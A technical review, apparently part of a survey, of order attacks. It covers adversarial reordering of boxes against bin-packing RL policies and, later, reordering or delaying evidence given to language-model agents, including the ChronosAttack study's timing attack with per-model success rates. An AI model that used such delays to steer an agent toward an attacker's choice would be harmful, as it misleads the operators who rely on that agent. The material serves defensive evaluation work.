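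Another drawback of RARL is that it trains the packer only on attacked sequences. When Pan and colleagues trained PCT this way, its utilization on ordinary sequences of whole-number boxes fell by 1.6 points with a window of 5 and by 5.0 points with a window of 20. A larger window lets the attacker produce sequences that differ more from ordinary ones, so training on them prepares the packer less well for ordinary sequences. Pictures of the packed containers suggest that the RARL packer learned to keep large spaces open, which later boxes did not always fit.

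### A weight on the attacked result

Pan and colleagues designed adjustable robust reinforcement learning (AR2L) to reduce this cost. Its objective adds the two results that matter:

$$\max_\pi\ \eta(\pi, P^o) + \alpha\, \eta(\pi, P^w).$$

Here $\eta$ is the packer's average utilization, $P^o$ is the ordinary environment, and $P^w$ is the environment in which the attacker reorders the boxes. The weight $\alpha$ is greater than 0 and at most 1.

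The one-dimensional packing problem from the first section shows what the weight does. Suppose 70% of jobs consist of the items 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 in that order, and the other 30% are just a 3 and a 2. Each job starts with empty bins of 6 units, and the policy cannot tell in advance which kind of job it has. We can compare Best Fit with a rule that never puts items of different sizes in the same bin.

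| Rule | Bins per job, ordinary order | Bins per job, attacked order |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Never mix sizes | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training would favor Best Fit, and RARL would favor the rule that never mixes. With a weight, the better rule is the one with the smaller total of ordinary bins plus $\alpha$ times attacked bins. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the totals are 2.9 for Best Fit and 3.0 for the other rule. At $\alpha = 1$ they are 4.1 and 4.0. Best Fit is better when $\alpha$ is below 0.75, and the other rule is better above it. The operator has to choose $\alpha$, because experiments can't determine how much ordinary performance to give up for protection.

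### A third network between the two extremes

AR2L does not train the packer directly on this objective. It uses a third environment $P^m$, which lies between the ordinary one and the attacked one. Write $\eta_o$, $\eta_w$ and $\eta_m$ for the packer's utilization in the ordinary, attacked and third environments, and $d_o$ and $d_w$ for the distances from the third environment to the ordinary and attacked ones. Pan and colleagues prove the lower bound

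$$\eta_o + \alpha\,\eta_w \ge (1+\alpha)\,\eta_m - C\,(d_o + \alpha\, d_w), \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The distance compares how two environments continue from the same state after the same action. It is 0 if they always continue alike and 1 if, in some state, they never do, and it is taken at the state and action where they differ most. The idea is that a packer which does well in an environment close to both others cannot do very badly in either.

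To build $P^m$, AR2L trains a network with the same design and the same moves as the attacker. Unlike the attacker, it earns the packer's own reward, so it gains by making the packer's job easier. Two penalties hold it back. One grows as it departs from the natural order, and the other, multiplied by $\alpha$, grows as it departs from the attacker's choices. Its training loss is

$$-\eta + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m \,\|\, e) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m \,\|\, w),$$

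where $m$ and $w$ are the probabilities that the third network and the attacker give to each box, and $e$ puts all the probability on the box already in front. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a common measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

The middle term cannot work as printed because it is infinite whenever $m$ gives any probability to a box that has zero probability under $e$, and the network gives every box some probability. Swapping the two arguments fixes this, because the term becomes $-\log m(\text{front box})$, which is finite. The penalties then behave sensibly. If the attacker leaves the front box in place 10% of the time, the penalties alone would make the third network leave it there 48% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 85% at $\alpha = 0.3$.

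One round of training has three stages:

1. Train the attacker against the current packer, as in RARL.
2. Train the third network to reorder boxes under the loss above.
3. Train the packer on the sequences that the third network has reordered.

The last two stages share the same episodes, so the third network needs no simulated packing of its own, though it still adds computation.

Approximate AR2L, a version that needs less computation, leaves out the third network. The packer trains on ordinary sequences, and after each episode the attacker reorders the recorded windows. Every placement then has two possible continuations, one ordinary and one attacked. A formula combines the packer's predicted values for both into one training target, with a parameter $\rho$ that limits how far the assumed environment may lie from the ordinary and attacked ones. The predictions contain errors, and Pan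 and colleagues report slightly worse results and sometimes unstable learning.

AR2L was not compared with a simpler option. Its objective is a weighted sum, so a developer could let the attacker reorder a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the training sequences and leave the rest unchanged. That share is 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and 23% at $\alpha = 0.3$. In ad allocation, mixing in 10% attacked data gave most of the benefit. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether AR2L's results come from the third network or just from training on both kinds of order.

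### The bound does not cover the packing task

The constant $C$ has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. Since $\gamma$ is 1 in the packing task, the denominator is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Before training, Pan and colleagues replace the whole constant with 1, which the proof does not justify.

Bounds of this form are weak even when $\gamma$ is below 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the usual proof, which counts the same probability of going wrong again at every step until the total exceeds 100%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and two environments at a distance of 0.1, the usual bound allows their values to differ by 990, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's bound, which they prove is the best possible, gives 90.8.

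Because packing episodes are finite, we can use a replacement without $\gamma$. We can run the same packer in two environments side by side, with the same boxes joining the line and the same random draws wherever possible.

1. As long as both runs have been identical, they can be made to continue identically with probability at least $1-d$, where $d$ is the distance between the two environments.
2. Over $H$ steps, they therefore stay identical throughout with probability at least $(1-d)^H$.
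3. If they stay identical, their utilization is the same. If they separate, it differs by at most 1, because utilization lies between 0 and 1.

It follows that

$$|\eta(\pi, P^1) - \eta(\pi, P^2)| \le 1-(1-d)^H \le Hd.$$

This argument is known as coupling. Lobel and Parr prove the same $(1-d)^t$ overlap after $t$ steps, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states the finite-horizon limit as the smaller of 1 and $H$ times the error per step. In AR2L's bound, $H$ can now take the place of the undefined constant $C$:

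$$\eta_o + \alpha\,\eta_w \ge (1+\alpha)\,\eta_m - H\,(d_o + \alpha\, d_w).$$

This guarantee is valid but useless for any serious attack. With 30 steps, a distance of 1% allows a difference of 26 points, and the simple limit $Hd$ reaches 100 points at a distance of 3.3%. A trained attacker produces a much larger distance. If in some state it moves another box to the front 90% of the time, the ordinary and attacked environments are about 0.9 apart, so the third environment's distances to them must add up to at least 0.9. At $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is then at least 27, while the term it is subtracted from is at most 2. At best, the bound guarantees that the two returns total at least −25, which is already known because neither can be negative. Using $1-(1-d)^H$ for each part instead of $Hd$ still gives a result no better than counting one of the two returns as zero.

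The coupling argument is more useful when applied only to the containers in which the attacker actually changes the order, since only those can change average utilization. An attacker that leaves 90% of containers untouched can therefore lower the average by at most 10 percentage points.

AR2L's convergence proof has the same gap. It shows that each round of updates shrinks the error in the value estimates by a factor of $\gamma$, so it guarantees no reduction when $\gamma$ is 1. This is easier to repair. Every box in the whole-number setting fills at least one of the container's 1,000 units, so no episode lasts more than 1,000 placements. One round of updates makes the estimates exact for containers that can take at most one more box, two rounds for those that can take at most two, and so on. As long as the third environment only reorders boxes, 1,000 rounds are enough. Both the original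 proof and the repair apply to exact tables of values, not to neural networks trained by PPO, so the evidence that AR2L works comes from its experiments.

### What the packers gained and lost

Pan and colleagues trained all their packers on top of PCT and let each one see as many upcoming boxes as its attacker did. Besides RARL, they compared CPPO, which constrains the worst results during training, and RfMDP, which estimates worst-case values from ordinary sequences. The table gives utilization in percent for a window of 20. "Attacked" means the packer's own attacker reordered every test sequence.

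| Packer | Whole-number sizes, ordinary | Whole-number sizes, attacked | Continuous sizes, ordinary | Continuous sizes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 77.0 | 41.9 | 65.8 | 35.9 |
| CPPO | 74.1 | 45.8 | 64.6 | 33.5 |
| RfMDP | 73.8 | 54.4 | 62.8 | 34.5 |
| RARL | 72.0 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 41.0 |
| AR2L, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 76.7 | 52.7 | 66.9 | 31.9 |
| AR2L, $\alpha = 1$ | 76.1 | 58.5 | 64.9 | 37.4 |
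| Approximate AR2L, $\alpha = 1$ | 73.4 | 57.6 | 64.8 | 34.5 |

With whole-number sizes, AR2L at $\alpha = 1$ recovered 0.2 points less utilization under attack than RARL, a difference within sampling error, and lost only 0.9 points on ordinary sequences. RARL would give a better average than plain PCT only if more than about 23% of streams were as hard as the attacked ones, compared with about 5% for AR2L.

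Raising the weight $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 gained 5.8 points under attack and lost 0.6 points on ordinary sequences. With a window of 5, AR2L at $\alpha = 1$ even outperformed PCT on ordinary sequences, 77.4% to 76.2%. Pan and colleagues think that mildly reordered sequences make the training data more varied and so help the packer generalize. That is plausible, but they tried only four weights and do not report repeated training runs, so some of the advantage may be luck.

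Part of what the packers learned may be about box size instead of order. Under attack, the average packed box measured 17.3 units for PCT, 19.3 for RARL and 20.7 for AR2L, compared with about 25 without an attack. The RARL packer placed two more boxes per container under attack than on ordinary sequences, so its remaining loss comes entirely from the boxes' smaller size. Small boxes are not inherently hard to pack. Lei and colleagues found that when the packer can choose from a buffer, utilization tends to be higher for distributions with smaller items. A useful control would be to train another packer on the attacker's boxes in random order. If it resisted the attack as well as AR2L does, practice with small boxes would explain the gain.

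### Repeated rows in the continuous results

The continuous results are less trustworthy. The printed rows for windows of 15 and 20 differ for AR2L but are almost the same for the other four packers. All 15 of RARL's numbers match exactly, and the rows for PCT, CPPO and RfMDP differ in only five of their 45 numbers, each by 0.1. Separate packers tested against separate attackers are unlikely to agree so closely, and with whole-number sizes PCT's attacked result fell from 48.6% to 41.9% between the same two windows.

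The repeated rows probably belong to the window of 15. PCT's repeated figure is 35.9%, and in the earlier test where PCT was given only the front box, it filled 36.4% against a window of 15 and 30.4% against a window of 20. If the rows do belong to the window of 15, the table's results for a window of 20 compare AR2L under the stronger attack with rivals under the weaker one. RARL's apparent lead of 3.6 points at that window would then be unreliable, and so would the finding that AR2L at $\alpha = 0.3$ did worse than PCT. The comparison at a window of 15 is probably fair, and there RARL filled 41.0%, AR2L 40.7% and PCT 35.9%.

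### A different range of products

Pan and colleagues also tested their packers, without retraining, on a dataset of 10,000 items of 4,668 kinds. The items follow a published scheme for generating realistic orders, and the pallet space measures 120 × 100 × 100. The packers trained with a window of 20 filled 48.7% (PCT), 48.8% (RARL) and 52.9% (AR2L) of the space. Those trained with a window of 15 filled 48.3%, 48.8% and 50.2%, respectively.

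AR2L's results also varied less than PCT's at a window of 20, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points compared with 10.1. RARL's training gave almost no benefit, although it had raised utilization under attack by 16.8 points. Training a policy to resist one attacker therefore does not necessarily prepare it for new products. The size of AR2L's gain is uncertain because Pan and colleagues do not report the number of test sequences. AR2L also had no clear advantage over PCT on the production line in RoboBPP.

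### Attacking the new policy

A retrained policy should be tested against a new attacker trained to exploit it. The old attacker learned to exploit the old policy, and the new policy may have learned only to handle the kinds of orders that attacker produces. Suppose retraining raises a packing policy's score against the old attacker from 42% to 59%. If a new attacker lowers the score to 43%, the policy is still almost as vulnerable as before, but to different orders. If the new attacker lowers it only to 57%, most of the improvement is real, at least for attacks of that type.

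*Defending against adversarial policies* describes a simulated game in which one player tries to run past another. The researchers alternated several times between training a defense and retraining the adversary, and new kinds of attack kept appearing, including one in which the adversary dropped onto its back and another in which it did the splits. They judged these results by eye, so the results don't measure how much harm the new attacks did.

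The description of AR2L's tests does not make clear whether the attackers were newly trained or came from the packers' own training. An attacker trained alongside a packer learns against a packer that keeps changing, and in each round the packer adapts after it. A new attacker, trained for as long as needed against the finished packer, might find worse orders. The 58.7% for RARL and the 58.5% for AR2L are therefore best read as upper limits on what the packers would reach against a stronger attack.

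A full retest could go as follows:

1. Freeze the new policy.
2. Train several attackers against it from random starting weights, with at least as much practice as the attackers of the old policy had.
3. Replay the old bad sequences and run the old attackers, to check that known failures have not returned.
4. Run attacks of types that played no part in training.
5. Measure the policy on ordinary and recorded streams, to find out what the added robustness cost.

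The fourth step guards against a subtler kind of overfitting, in which a policy becomes good only at the sequences that one type of attacker finds. A fresh attacker with the same design and window as the training attacker may not reveal this, because it is likely to find similar sequences. If training used a learned attacker with a window of 10, the evaluator could reserve other attacks for testing, such as local search on fixed sets of boxes, a program that always serves the smallest box, and changes in the order trucks unload. Pan and colleagues used the same type of attacker with the same window for training and testing, so their main results cannot rule out this overfitting. Once developers train on the failures from a reserved attack, that attack is no longer an independent test, and the evaluator needs another.

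Learned schedulers also need this kind of testing, but two recent ones were tested only with random disturbances. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) deals with jobs that arrive at random and machines that fail. Its schedules were 1.1% shorter on average than the mean of twelve simple rules, but at least one of those rules beat it on two of the eight problem sizes. Testing a scheduler with random arrivals can miss rare failures, just as testing a packer with shuffled items can.

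*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* runs several simple rules on each sequence of jobs and uses the best result as a reference, which would also suit a retest. No operator could know the winning rule in advance, but this reference takes far less computation than the offline optimum. If the best simple rule packs every box in a held-back sequence and the retrained packer does not, the failure was avoidable, and the developers can use the sequence to decide what to work on next.

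## Reordering the evidence given to language-model agents

Language models also receive their inputs in some order. An agent, a language model that acts through software tools, might query three tools about a supplier and read the answers as they arrive. An order attack changes only the sequence in which the agent reads them.

The result is easier to interpret than in packing, where the right placement can depend on the order and a loss may be unavoidable. An agent that waits for all three answers has the same evidence in every order, so it should normally reach the same decision. If the decision changes, that is a fault the evaluator can detect without computing an offline optimum.

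When reordering the evidence changes a model's decision, the change doesn't show which decision was wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) makes this point about models that pick the better of two texts. If the verdict changes when the texts swap places, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so swapping doesn't necessarily lower average accuracy. But an attacker who knows which order gives the wrong verdict can use it every time.

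### When order carries meaning

The test works only if the order is irrelevant to the question. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) gives a counterexample with three reports about a storm. The storm starts as a tropical depression and strengthens to Category 2, and then the port restricts ship movements because gales are likely. The restriction looks justified in this order but premature in reverse. However, each report includes its own time, so a careful reader could restore the sequence. Order is essential only when the items lack such labels, as in a list of undated instructions where later ones replace earlier ones. An evaluator can add dates or version numbers before shuffling and then expect the same answer in every order.

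Questions can also refer to the position of a piece of evidence. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) shuffled the images that accompany a question. They had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset because their wording referred to an image's position.

Timing also matters when an agent acts before all the evidence has arrived. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks in which helper agents send results to a main agent while it works. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42, and the agent should keep the agreement. Nine agents completed an average of 29.7% of the tasks when all results arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived one at a time. Every agent did worse with separate delivery, by 1 to 6 percentage points. The helpers ran again in each mode and could produce different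 results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), shopping agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. Position in the search results had little effect on the strongest models' choices. Like a packing robot, the agents often committed on incomplete evidence, buying before they had compared offers, and a seller can exploit this by replying faster.

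### Examples, answer options and candidates

Research on models' sensitivity to order began with the worked examples that users put in a prompt to show a model what to do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Order Matters* that in 2021 Zhao, Wallace and colleagues changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points by reordering the examples. A year later, Yao Lu and colleagues found that a model could perform close to the best known results or near chance, depending on the order. Zheng and colleagues documented a similar effect in 2023 for models that judge pairs of answers, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did so in 2024 for the options in multiple-choice questions.

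Newer models are still sensitive to the order of examples. Li and colleagues tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Across their models, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the examples changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that the spread between orders grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks but not on classification tasks.

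In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) reordered the answer options given to ten models that choose from a list in a single step, for example to route a customer's request. Their worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order tested. On hard knowledge questions, it was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than average accuracy. When OpenAI's Decisions API classified requests, its worst-case accuracy was 2.2% lower than its average with 4 options and 55.8% lower with 151.

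Part of that increase comes from the method, which tests as many orders as there are options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each order would get all 4 orders right on 96% of questions, but all 151 right on only 22%. Real errors cluster on certain questions, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. The larger loss is still relevant to security, because an attacker with more options to rearrange has more orders to try.

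Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models on several kinds of input, using six orders for each question. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one order changed the answer.

| What changed places | Average of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Passages of evidence | 41 | 13 | 24 | 23 |
| Ranked documents | 26 | 8 | 11 | 26 |
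| Images | 24 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Text and images together | 50 | 25 | 26 | 24 |

Not all of these changes are due to order, because a model can answer differently when it receives the same input twice. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this by repeating one order six times. On medical questions with passages of evidence, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 11% of questions without reordering and on 20% with it, so more than half of the apparent order effect was randomness. On multiple-choice questions, about 51% to 75% of the changes remained after subtracting this baseline. The researchers ran this control on only two Gemini models, so the share for the other models is unknown.

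Models acting as judges vary just as widely in their sensitivity to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping two answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever text came second in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs and favored the second text much less strongly.

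*Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead measures how far position A's share of wins is from one half. The distance ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A low value doesn't prove that a judge is consistent, because a judge that switched equally often in both directions would score zero.

The order in which several agents speak can also affect the outcome. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), four agents with roles such as regulator and risk manager reviewed the same 5,760 applications in turn. Approval rates ranged from 36.4% to 97.8% depending on the sequence. But each agent responds to those before it, so changing the sequence also changes the text that later agents read.

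### An attack that only delays tool results

*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) exploits agents' sensitivity to input order by delaying tool results. The attacker can hold a result back for a limited time but cannot alter, add, remove or speed up any result. Someone who controlled a queue or proxy between the tools and the agent would have this power.

The agent chose a cloud backup provider in one task and a shipping partner in the other. In each task it received three tool results and had three candidates to choose from, one of which was the attacker's target. The cloud results normally arrived in the order reliability, risk, cost. Delaying the reliability result by 136 milliseconds moved it to the end. In the shipping task, delaying the delivery report by 66 milliseconds put it after the claims report. The prompt included an instruction to use all the evidence together and not to treat arrival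 position as a sign of importance.

In the main test, the results arrived one at a time. After each result, the agent made a choice it could later change, and its earlier choices and summaries stayed in the conversation. A second test removed these earlier choices and summaries by putting all three results in a single message, so that only their order in the text differed. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose the target, with 30 runs per order in the main test and 10 in the second.

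| Model and task | One at a time, usual order | One at a time, attacked order | Single message, usual order | Single message, attacked order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cloud | 0 | 83.3 | 10 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shipping | 10 | 66.7 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, cloud | 100 | 6.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shipping | 100 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, cloud | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 50 |
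| DeepSeek V4 Flash, shipping | 13.3 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cloud | 46.7 | 93.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude's results in the cloud task show that the order of the text alone can reverse a decision. Gemini's large shift in the same task disappeared when it received the results in one message, so the shift probably depended on the provisional choices. DeepSeek shifted little in the main test, but in the cloud task its rate rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 runs with a single message.

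### How much the attack results prove

The largest effects are too big to be chance. If a model chooses the target with probability $p$, the standard error of the share measured in $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a measured rate is at most 9.1 percentage points for 30 runs, 12.9 for 15 and 15.8 for 10. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.3% runs from about 66% to 93%. Its result of 0 out of 30 in the usual order is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the shift is large even after allowing for sampling error.

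The small effects are much less certain. In the main cloud test, DeepSeek went from 2 target choices out of 30 to 4 out of 30. The standard error of this difference is 7.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or about 20 points.

Vashagh measured the usual order again in a separate experiment with 15 runs per condition, and Claude chose the cloud target in 26.7% of runs, compared with 46.7% the first time. The difference has a standard error of 14.6 points, so chance could easily explain it. But the size of the attack's effect on Claude remains uncertain, because the rise to 93.3% is 47 points from one baseline and 67 from the other.

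Another discrepancy is harder to attribute to chance. With all the shipping results together in the usual order, Gemini chose the target in 6 of 10 runs in one experiment and in all 15 in another. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, though this is one of many comparisons that could have shown a large gap. Small differences between the prompts may also have contributed.

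A more serious limitation is that Vashagh found the attacked orders on GPT-5.6 Sol and applied them unchanged to the other models. This can make another model look more robust than it is, as can testing a packing policy with an attacker trained on a different policy. The separate experiment with other orders gives evidence of this. In the shipping task, a larger rearrangement lowered Gemini's target rate from 100% to 6.7%, while the fixed attacked order had lowered it only to 80%. The same level of rearrangement lowered DeepSeek's rate from 33.3% to 0%.

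Three results can be ordered in only six ways, so an evaluator could test every order on every model. At 30 runs per order, this would take 180 runs for each model and task. The study has only two tasks and scores choices by whether they match the target, not by whether they are correct. The results therefore show that decisions depend on order, but not that the attack made them worse. Repeating the study with tasks that have known best answers would measure any harm.

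### Fixed orders and votes

The simplest remedy is to wait until every result has arrived and then present them together in a fixed order. In Vashagh's tests, this lowered the target rate to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude in both tasks. Gemini still chose the target every time, but it usually chose it without an attack too. However, the agent has to wait for the slowest tool, and it needs a time limit in case a tool never returns a result.

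Some software already fixes the order in which a model reads tool results. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examined LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model calls several tools at once, LangGraph's standard component returns the results in the order of the calls, regardless of the order in which the tools finish. It did so in all 33 cases tested, so delaying a tool would not have changed what the model read. But the tools' actions, such as writing to a database, still took effect in the order they finished, which differed from the intended order in 24 of the 33 cases. Running the calls one after another prevented this but took longer.

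Fixing the order prevents an attacker from choosing it but leaves the model as sensitive to order as before, so the agent may make the same arbitrary choice every time. Vashagh's other remedy can reveal this sensitivity. It runs the model separately on all six orders, accepts a candidate only if at least four runs agree, and otherwise abstains. In the cloud task, Claude's votes split three to three in all ten trials, so the system always abstained. With a fixed order, Claude had never chosen the target, and an operator could not have learned from that result that half of the possible orders led to a different choice.

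The two remedies can give opposite decisions. In the shipping task, Gemini chose the target in every run with the fixed order. With the vote, another candidate won eight of the ten trials and the system abstained in the other two. Neither result can be called correct without a known right answer, but a disagreement like this is a good reason to ask a person.

Voting over all orders soon takes too much computation, because even five results have 120 orders. A system can instead draw a few orders at random. Even one random shuffle stops an attacker from choosing what the model reads first, although the answer then depends partly on which order is drawn.

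Paruchuri and colleagues compared policies that use one to six queries per question on Gemini models. A single query was right 62.9% of the time. Asking twice and abstaining when the answers differed gave 64.8% accuracy on the roughly 80% of questions that the system answered. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because the skipped questions are likely to be hard. A majority vote over three orders also reached 64.8%, without abstaining on disagreements, while a vote over six reached 64.0%. Two queries detected between 47% and 80% of the questions whose answers changed across six orders, so agreement between two is only moderate evidence of stability.

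Combining a model's predictions over many orders still leaves some sensitivity to order when the list of options is long. Liu and colleagues trained a small decision model and measured the gap between its average and worst-case accuracy. Averaging its predictions over eight random orders reduced the gap from 10.4 to 3.5 points. On lists of more than eight options, rotating the list so that each option appeared once in every position did worse than eight random orders, probably because rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other.

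### Changing the model itself

In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to ignore order. This changed its accuracy and consistency by less than half a point on all five datasets.

Tree attention, a change to how the model processes options, can completely remove the effect of their order. Normally, a model can use the text of earlier options when it processes a later one, so an option's position affects how the model represents it. With tree attention, the model processes each option using the question but not the other options, and gives all options the same starting position. It therefore computes the same score for an option in every order. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this closed the gap between average and worst-case accuracy without lowering the average of 67.9%. Applying it to a finished model without retraining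 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Tree attention needs only one pass, but it requires access to the model's internals. It may also suit tool results less well than answer options, because an agent often has to use one result to interpret another.

The obvious training method is to show the model each example in several random orders. This can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, training on eight orders of each example raised the Llama model's consistency on school mathematics problems from 56.8% to 58.0%, but its accuracy fell from 22.9% to 14.4%. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every order is perfectly consistent, so an evaluator has to report both consistency and accuracy.

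Chu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers across different orders. Each answer earns a reward $R$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Let $\bar{R}$ be the average reward over eight orders of the same question, and $b$ the average over all questions in the batch. Training then strengthens or weakens an answer according to

$$A = \alpha(\bar{R}-b) + (1-\alpha)(R-\bar{R}).$$

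The $\bar{R}-b$ term is meant to reward stability and the $R-\bar{R}$ term to reward accuracy. But with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, $\bar{R}$ cancels, leaving $A = (R-b)/2$. A correct answer then earns the same credit whether the model succeeds or fails on the other seven orders. The method still worked better than training on shuffled copies. On a question-answering dataset, it raised accuracy from 58.7% to 62.5% and consistency from 81.2% to 84.7%. At this setting, the gain can't come from a separate reward for stability. A plausible explanation is that the formula keeps reinforcing correct answers to questions the model already gets right in every order, while methods that compare only answers to the same question get no training signal from them.

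*PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system most similar to the packing attacker. A small network searches for the order of worked examples that most increases a language model's error, and the language model then trains on that order. Training alternates between the two, as in adversarial training for packing. The small network estimates how much swapping each pair of examples would increase the error, then converts these estimates into a table of probabilities for placing each example in each position. Because this calculation is smooth, the small network can learn directly from the language model's error.

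Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on four tasks it had not been trained on, scoring its answers by their overlap with reference answers. With four worked examples there are only 24 orders, so they tried them all to find the worst one.

| Training method | Average score | Score in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Randomly shuffled examples | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| Against the order-choosing network | 63.1 | 39.6 |

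Random shuffling gave almost no protection, but training against the network raised both scores. The test covered every order, so a weak attacker can't explain the improvement, as it might in the packing results. In the worst order, the trained model still scored more than a third below its average.
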